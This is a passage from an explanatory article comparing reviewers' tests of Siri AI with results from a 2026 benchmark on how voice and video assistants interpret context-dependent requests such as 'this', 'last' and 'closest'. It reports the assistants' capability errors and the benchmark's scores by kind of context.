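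The simplest on-screen request in Pogue's log also worked. After a restaurant server used Pogue's phone to photograph him and his wife, Pogue said "Send this to Nicki", and Siri AI sent the photo. With only one photo on the screen, there was little doubt about what "this" meant, so the result doesn't show whether Siri AI could identify "that one" in a grid of forty photos.

### "Last", "latest" and "closest"

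Pogue also asked for the name of the barbecue restaurant he and his wife had visited "last time we were in Austin". Siri AI named Terry Black's BBQ, based on his photos, and Pogue later found the picture. The question resembles the one about a Japanese barbecue restaurant in the OmniQuery diary study, but Pogue was in Austin when he asked, so interpreting "last time" also had to exclude the current visit.

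The answer doesn't prove that Siri AI interpreted "last time" correctly. If Pogue's library contained photos of only one barbecue restaurant in Austin, a search without those words would have found the same place. A better test would use a library with photos of a different restaurant from each of two earlier visits.

In Viticci's July tests, Siri AI failed on an easier request of this kind. When he asked for his latest screenshot, it chose an older one. Screenshots have exact dates, so finding the latest requires only sorting them. Siri AI was also inconsistent about Phoebe Bridgers's latest single. It gave the right answer when Viticci asked by voice, but returned a record from two years earlier when he typed the question.

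Like "last", "closest" requires a set of candidates, an order and a limit. On the way out of a conference session, Pogue asked for "the closest food of any kind". Siri AI directed him to Farmer's Fridge, about 450 feet away, which was a vending machine inside a locked government building. The order was right, but the set of candidates included a place he couldn't enter. Siri AI also didn't say that it was a vending machine, so Pogue couldn't notice the problem before he walked there.

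A more informative reply can prevent such mistakes. When Pogue asked how long it would take to drive from home to Providence, Rhode Island, with a stop in Middletown, Siri AI gave separate times for the drive to "Middletown, Connecticut" and from there to Providence. Rhode Island also has a Middletown, so naming the state would have shown him if Siri AI had chosen the wrong one.

Similarly, one user in *The Siri AI data sources testing and discovery thread*, a forum discussion of the first beta, reported that Siri AI couldn't consistently tell whether "go home" meant their main residence or their cottage. It said it would remember the preferred address but didn't do so reliably. This is only one person's report about an early version.

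### Pointing a camera

In July, Viticci photographed a large ship using Siri's camera mode. Siri AI correctly identified it as the Palinuro, an Italian Navy training vessel, and answered his follow-up questions. Tom's Guide had similar success identifying a garden weed and the type of fuel a car needed.

In these cases, users selected the object by aiming the phone at it, so it was probably large and near the middle of the picture. These successes don't show that an assistant in camera glasses could follow a pointing finger, which models in the research on pointing often failed to do.

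### Which device should respond, and when

An assistant has to determine whether it should respond before it can interpret a request. When Persaud spoke to an Apple Watch, an iPhone often answered instead, sometimes from another room. Pressing a button on the watch was the only reliable solution. Gemini was better at choosing between a nearby phone and watch. The choice of device can change the answer, because "this" may refer to something on the watch's screen that isn't on the phone's.

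During a live show, podfeet read aloud an old blog post that contained the line "Gee thanks, Siri, great job". A HomePod mini in the room replied that it was always nice to be appreciated. The line contained the assistant's name, but podfeet was quoting it to an audience, and the original remark was sarcastic.

*Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models distinguish real requests from things that only resemble them, and how well they work out what the user wants when the request is real. The benchmark, published in September, has 2,078 scenes in Chinese and English, about two thirds with video and the rest with only sound. In 1,631 scenes, the user wants something from the assistant. In the other 447, someone says or does something that only resembles a request.

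A language model wrote the scripts. For scenes meant to need context, the researchers gave another model only the user's words and rejected the script if that model could fully infer the request. Software then generated most of the scenes, and 30 actors performed 277.

Eleven of the 14 models responded to more than half of the scenes that contained no request. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, responding to 27.5 percent of those with video and 16 percent of those with sound only. Its error rate was 26 percentage points above its average when the apparent request came from a television or another person in the background.

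A model can also appear to understand users well because it responds to almost everything. In the sound-only scenes, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite recovered 78 percent of the key information about real requests, more than any other model, but it responded to 81 percent of the scenes without a request.

### How much of the context models recover

The benchmark classifies requests by the context they need. Some depend on something visible, such as "the item on the left", and some on a sound, such as an alarm. Others need both, as in "Which of these instruments makes that sound?" A separate classification covers what else the model has to work out:

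| Context needed | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Current scene | Interpret the request from the words and what is happening now |
| Earlier events | Remember what happened, or in what order |
| Earlier conversation | Use what the user and the assistant have already discussed |
| Speaker identity | Work out which person or voice the user means |
| Emotional state | Recognise stress, urgency or hesitation, for example |

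To score the answers, Chen and colleagues divided each request into key points, the facts that an appropriate response might depend on. Another language model counted how many of these the tested model had included in its description of the request. In one scene, a user says "Hey, agent, mute that sound." The three key points are that the user wants to mute a notification, that the sound is a chime from a nearby device, and that the device is a phone someone is holding at the bottom of the picture.

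Seed 2.0 Lite got two of the three key points. It missed the last because it mentioned the user's phone but not the hand or the position. An assistant with that description could probably still have muted the right phone, so a missed key point doesn't always mean a failed request. The scores may therefore make the models look somewhat worse than they would be in use.

The researchers compared the sources of the key points in 1,060 scenes with video. GPT-5.4 received only a transcript and the text of the assistant's earlier replies, while the other models also received the video and sound.

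| Key points recovered (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Seed 2.0 Lite | GPT-5.4, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spoken request | 83 | 84 | 76 | 79 |
| Things in view | 49 | 47 | 55 | 20 |
| Sounds | 47 | 46 | 47 | 34 |
| Earlier conversation | 42 | 58 | 62 | 59 |

All four models handled the words of the request much better than the context around them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score for scenes with video, but it recovered the least information from earlier conversation, even though it received the assistant's previous replies as text. GPT-5.4 recovered more without access to sound or video, so Gemini had usable context that it didn't include in its answer.

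GPT-5.4 also recovered a fifth of the visual key points without any visual input. Some were probably easy to guess from the conversation. In a subset of the visual key points, it recovered 32 percent of those that shared at least a fifth of their main words with the text it had received, but only 11 percent of the rest.

Averaged across the systems, scores on scenes where the request depended on earlier conversation were about 2 points above the systems' usual level. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier turns often state the user's goal or list the options, which makes the current request clearer. On indirect requests, where users described a problem instead of asking for help, scores were 7 points below the usual level with video and 8 points below with sound only.

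These results may also apply to voice assistants that need to respond quickly. In the sound-only scenes, GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI designed for live conversation, recovered 63 percent of the key points, while GPT-5.4 recovered 68 percent from a transcript. A cascade with a strong language model was therefore still competitive in 2026, at least against this direct system.

The published results table has no score for people, so it doesn't show how far the models are from human performance. It does compare generated scenes with recordings of actors. On the Chinese scenes with video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72 percent overall on the generated scenes and 74 percent on the acted ones. The open model Qwen3-Omni-Think fell from 61 to 54 percent, partly because it transcribed the actors' speech less accurately. The actors were following scripts, though, so ordinary users may be harder to understand.

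Chen and colleagues also checked whether a correct interpretation leads to better responses. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro respond to 200 scenes twice, once with the correct interpretation in its input and once without it. People who didn't know which response was which judged 40 percent of the pairs equally good and preferred the response written with the interpretation in 86 percent of the rest. Supplying the interpretation therefore improved about half of the responses and made about 9 percent worse.

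### Results by kind of query

The benchmark tested models directly and did not include Siri AI. A finished assistant also has a search index, permissions and rules about when to listen, so it can perform better or worse than its model alone. The table therefore lists the reviewers' results for Siri AI separately from the benchmark's results for the three models that received video and sound.

| Kind of query | Siri AI: what worked | Siri AI: what failed | Benchmark and strength of evidence |
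|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | "Turn those on as well"; "how about San Francisco?" | Frequent trouble, according to Tom's Guide | Models recovered 42–62% of key points from earlier conversation. Moderate evidence, though the product tests were mostly on betas |
| On-screen "this" | A route, a booking email and a new photo | No clear failure in these accounts | No separate score. Weak evidence from three requests |
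| Pointed-at "this" | A ship, a weed and a car, with the phone aimed at them | No result for a pointing finger | Models recovered 47–55% of visual key points. Weak evidence for products |
| "Recent" | No result for "recent photos" | No result for "recent photos" | No separate score. No direct evidence in these accounts |
| "Last" or "latest" | The restaurant from the last visit to Austin | The latest screenshot; the latest single, when typed | No separate score. Weak evidence, with the failures on a beta |
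| Percentage over photos | No result | No result | No separate score. No direct evidence in these accounts |

Siri AI's success with recent text messages shows only that the index contained new messages, not how far back Siri AI would look for "recent photos". A reviewer could test this with a library like the one with the wedding and the trip abroad, where each cut-off gives a different set of photos. The ten-photo album with the hats could test percentages, because the figure in the answer would show what the assistant had counted.
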